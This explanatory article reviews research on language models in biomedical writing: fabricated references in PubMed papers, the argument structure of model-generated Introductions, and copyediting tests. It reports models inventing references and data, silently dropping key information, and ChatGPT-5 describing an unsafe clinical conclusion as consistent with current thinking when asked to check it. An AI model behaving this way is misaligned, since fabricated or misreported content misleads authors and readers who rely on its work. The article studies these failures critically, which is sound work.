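In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Over the whole period, the analysis found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers, about one in 24,000 of the references it verified, according to NZ Optics' *fake citations abound in medical literature*. The rate rose most sharply from mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. This timing points to language models, but it can't prove that a model invented any particular reference.

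Invented references are still rare compared with language model use. The preprint estimates that 77% of full papers from 2025 had help from a model. Even if every 2025 paper with an invented reference were among them, only about one in 350 assisted papers would have had one. R&D World reports that Topaz called the findings "conservative underestimates", so the true rate is probably higher.

The audit's figures are for whole papers, so they don't show which sections the fake references came from. Introductions and Discussions are probably the most likely places, because they discuss earlier research. How an author uses the model probably matters too, since asking for a paragraph with supporting literature requires new references, while correcting an Introduction's grammar doesn't.

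Holzwarth and colleagues cite the audit and a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that invented citations are increasing. They infer that scientists sometimes fail to check a model's output critically.

The damage a fake reference does depends on what it supports. If the leg-cramp team cites a fake survey for the statement that cramps disturb sleep, its trial results are unaffected, but a fake study of the proposed nerve mechanism would undermine part of the Discussion. Topaz and the integrity researcher David Resnik both told Retraction Watch that whether to retract a paper should depend on the role of the citation. Topaz gave the example of a paper in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, by contrast, argue that retracting such papers might make authors check their references more carefully.

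Some of the affected papers could influence treatment. R&D World reports that the audit found fake references in 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the flagged papers, none of them because of the references.

Monnerat worries more about real references that are misdescribed, such as a paper that found an association but is cited as proof of a cause. Checking that the cited paper exists would not catch this error. He is reporting a personal observation, though, and does not estimate how often it happens.

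An Introduction can also mislead even if none of its references are false. Kobak told 王 that using models to write or revise Introductions could distort the prevailing view of a field, because any bias in a model would enter the literature. To measure this, researchers would have to compare the studies and viewpoints in model-assisted and unassisted Introductions on the same subject.

*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026) measured something narrower, the order of the argument. It compared 76 published linguistics Introductions with 608 that four models, given two prompts each, wrote for the same papers. It divided each text into segments using a standard scheme with three "moves": establishing the subject, pointing out what is missing, and presenting the new study. These moves contain ten smaller steps, such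 as reviewing earlier research or indicating a gap. The ranges below cover all eight combinations of model and prompt.

| Measure | Human Introductions | Generated Introductions |
|---|---|---|
| Different moves per Introduction, out of 3 | 2.67 | 2.93 to 3.00 |
| Different steps per Introduction, out of 10 | 5.3 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Introductions with the group's commonest sequence of three steps | 25% | 33% to 61% |
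| Segments reviewing earlier research | 26.5% | 19.9% to 25.9% |
| Segments indicating a gap | 9.6% | 7.1% to 16.0% |

Each generated Introduction contained more kinds of rhetorical step than a typical human one, but the generated Introductions varied less. Almost all of them included every move, while human authors often left one out. Explaining the scheme of moves and steps to the models made their Introductions more rigid.

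The models received the paper's content and reference list, so the experiment can't show whether a model would choose a narrower range of literature. It also tested drafting in linguistics, while most of the traces in biomedical papers probably come from editing. A model that edits an Introduction sentence by sentence will largely keep the order of the argument.

### Numbers and procedures in Results and Methods

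王 reports that Kobak regards traces of language models in Results sections as a warning sign because the models tend to invent data. Monnerat describes models that fill a gap in a results paragraph with a plausible number or approve a statistical test that doesn't suit the data. Both are good reasons for concern, but neither comes with a measurement.

Evanko and Di Natale counted the Methods sections in which a detector found machine-written text, but didn't check whether the procedures were correct. No one seems to have published a count of the numbers or procedures that a model changed while editing biomedical papers.

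The closest evidence comes from a small copyediting test. In *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, August, Gray and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o edit one paragraph from each of the four main sections of two draft papers by Ugandan researchers. GPT-4o removed ten pieces of key information from one of the papers, including citations and a reference to a table. The test covered only two paragraphs per section, so it can't show which section is at greatest risk.

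The researchers had also told the model to point out unclear text instead of revising it. It pointed out none, while a professional editor working on the same paragraphs queried seven passages. This could matter a great deal in Methods. If the leg-cramp team wrote "participants stretched each calf three times in one hour before bed", an editor might ask whether they did three stretches in a row or spread them over the hour, while a model may choose the wrong reading without mentioning the ambiguity.

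*MacAma* is a system in which several AI agents carry out a meta-analysis and draft the paper. Its developers classified the edits that people made to one draft, and 65% concerned grammar and prose, 25% logic and argument, and 10% facts or data. The draft therefore contained some factual mistakes, but this is only limited evidence about rewording, because it comes from a single paper that the system had drafted in full. The percentages are also shares of edits, not of sentences or numbers, so they don't give an error rate.

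Even a very low error rate could affect many papers. Suppose a Methods section contains 100 exact details, and a model wrongly changes one detail in 1,000. If the errors are independent, 9.5% of the sections it edits will contain at least one error (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Authors would catch some of these errors. Researchers could measure the real rate by having models edit published Methods sections and using a program to compare every number and unit before and after. This would be easier than judging whether an edit has changed the meaning of a Discussion.

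### What second-language authors gain

The same copyediting test shows why authors accept these risks. GPT-4o made 83 changes for readability, of which the researchers judged 51 to be improvements, 20 neutral and 12 harmful. The human editor made 21 changes, of which 19 were improvements and one was harmful. The model made more than twice as many improvements as the editor, but the author would have to find the 12 harmful changes.

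The model was also much cheaper and faster than the editor. It returned each paragraph almost at once, while the editor needed about four hours for each full paper. August and colleagues cite research in which people writing in English as a second language spent 30% to 51% more time on a paper than native speakers. In a study of early-career researchers in Colombia, 59% had paid for editing, and premium editing cost nearly half their average salary. Researchers for whom editing is that expensive may have to go without it if they don't use a model.

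However, the team warns that content filters can limit access by blocking words related to sexual and reproductive health, the subject of the Ugandan papers.

Other evidence suggests the benefits go beyond individual sentences. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports a study in which researchers in Asian countries had the largest gains in productivity. The study also found that before language models, papers with complex language were more likely to be published, but not afterwards. This may be fairer to people who struggle with English, but it also means editors can no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work.

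A model's help is probably most useful in the Discussion, which Spanish researchers rated the hardest section to write in English. But an author who struggles to choose between "may", "could" and "is likely to" may also struggle to notice that a model has replaced one with another. The people who benefit most from the help could therefore be the least able to check it. None of these studies tested that directly.

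### Thinking through the interpretation

Holzwarth and colleagues raise a concern that applies even if a model never alters a fact. They argue that writing is closely tied to thinking, so researchers who hand over the writing and only proofread the result may reflect less and overlook weak arguments. Holzwarth told 王 that thinking an idea through and putting it into words is an essential part of research.

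This argument applies most strongly to the Discussion. To explain why stretching might prevent cramps, the leg-cramp team has to decide whether its data support a mechanism. A team member writing that explanation may discover that the data don't, but a model can write it without anyone on the team having considered the question.

Matsubara, Matsubara and Kotani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, show how a bad inference can remain in the text after this process. They gave ChatGPT-5 a list of points about placenta percreta, a dangerous condition in which the placenta grows through the wall of the womb, and asked for a short article. Most of the points were correct, but one was the conclusion that well-prepared secondary-level hospitals might now manage such cases. The researchers consider this conclusion unsafe and had included it as a trap.

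The article was fluent and all nine references were appropriate, but the unsafe conclusion remained. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to check the content, it added some caution about the need for preparation but described the framing as consistent with current thinking. The model had turned an existing weak inference into a convincing paragraph, which an inexperienced author could easily have accepted.

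The experiment had no comparison group of people writing the article themselves, so it doesn't show that unaided writers would have noticed the problem. It also concerned drafting, whereas an author who works out an argument in Portuguese and then has a model translate it has already done the thinking Holzwarth wants to protect.
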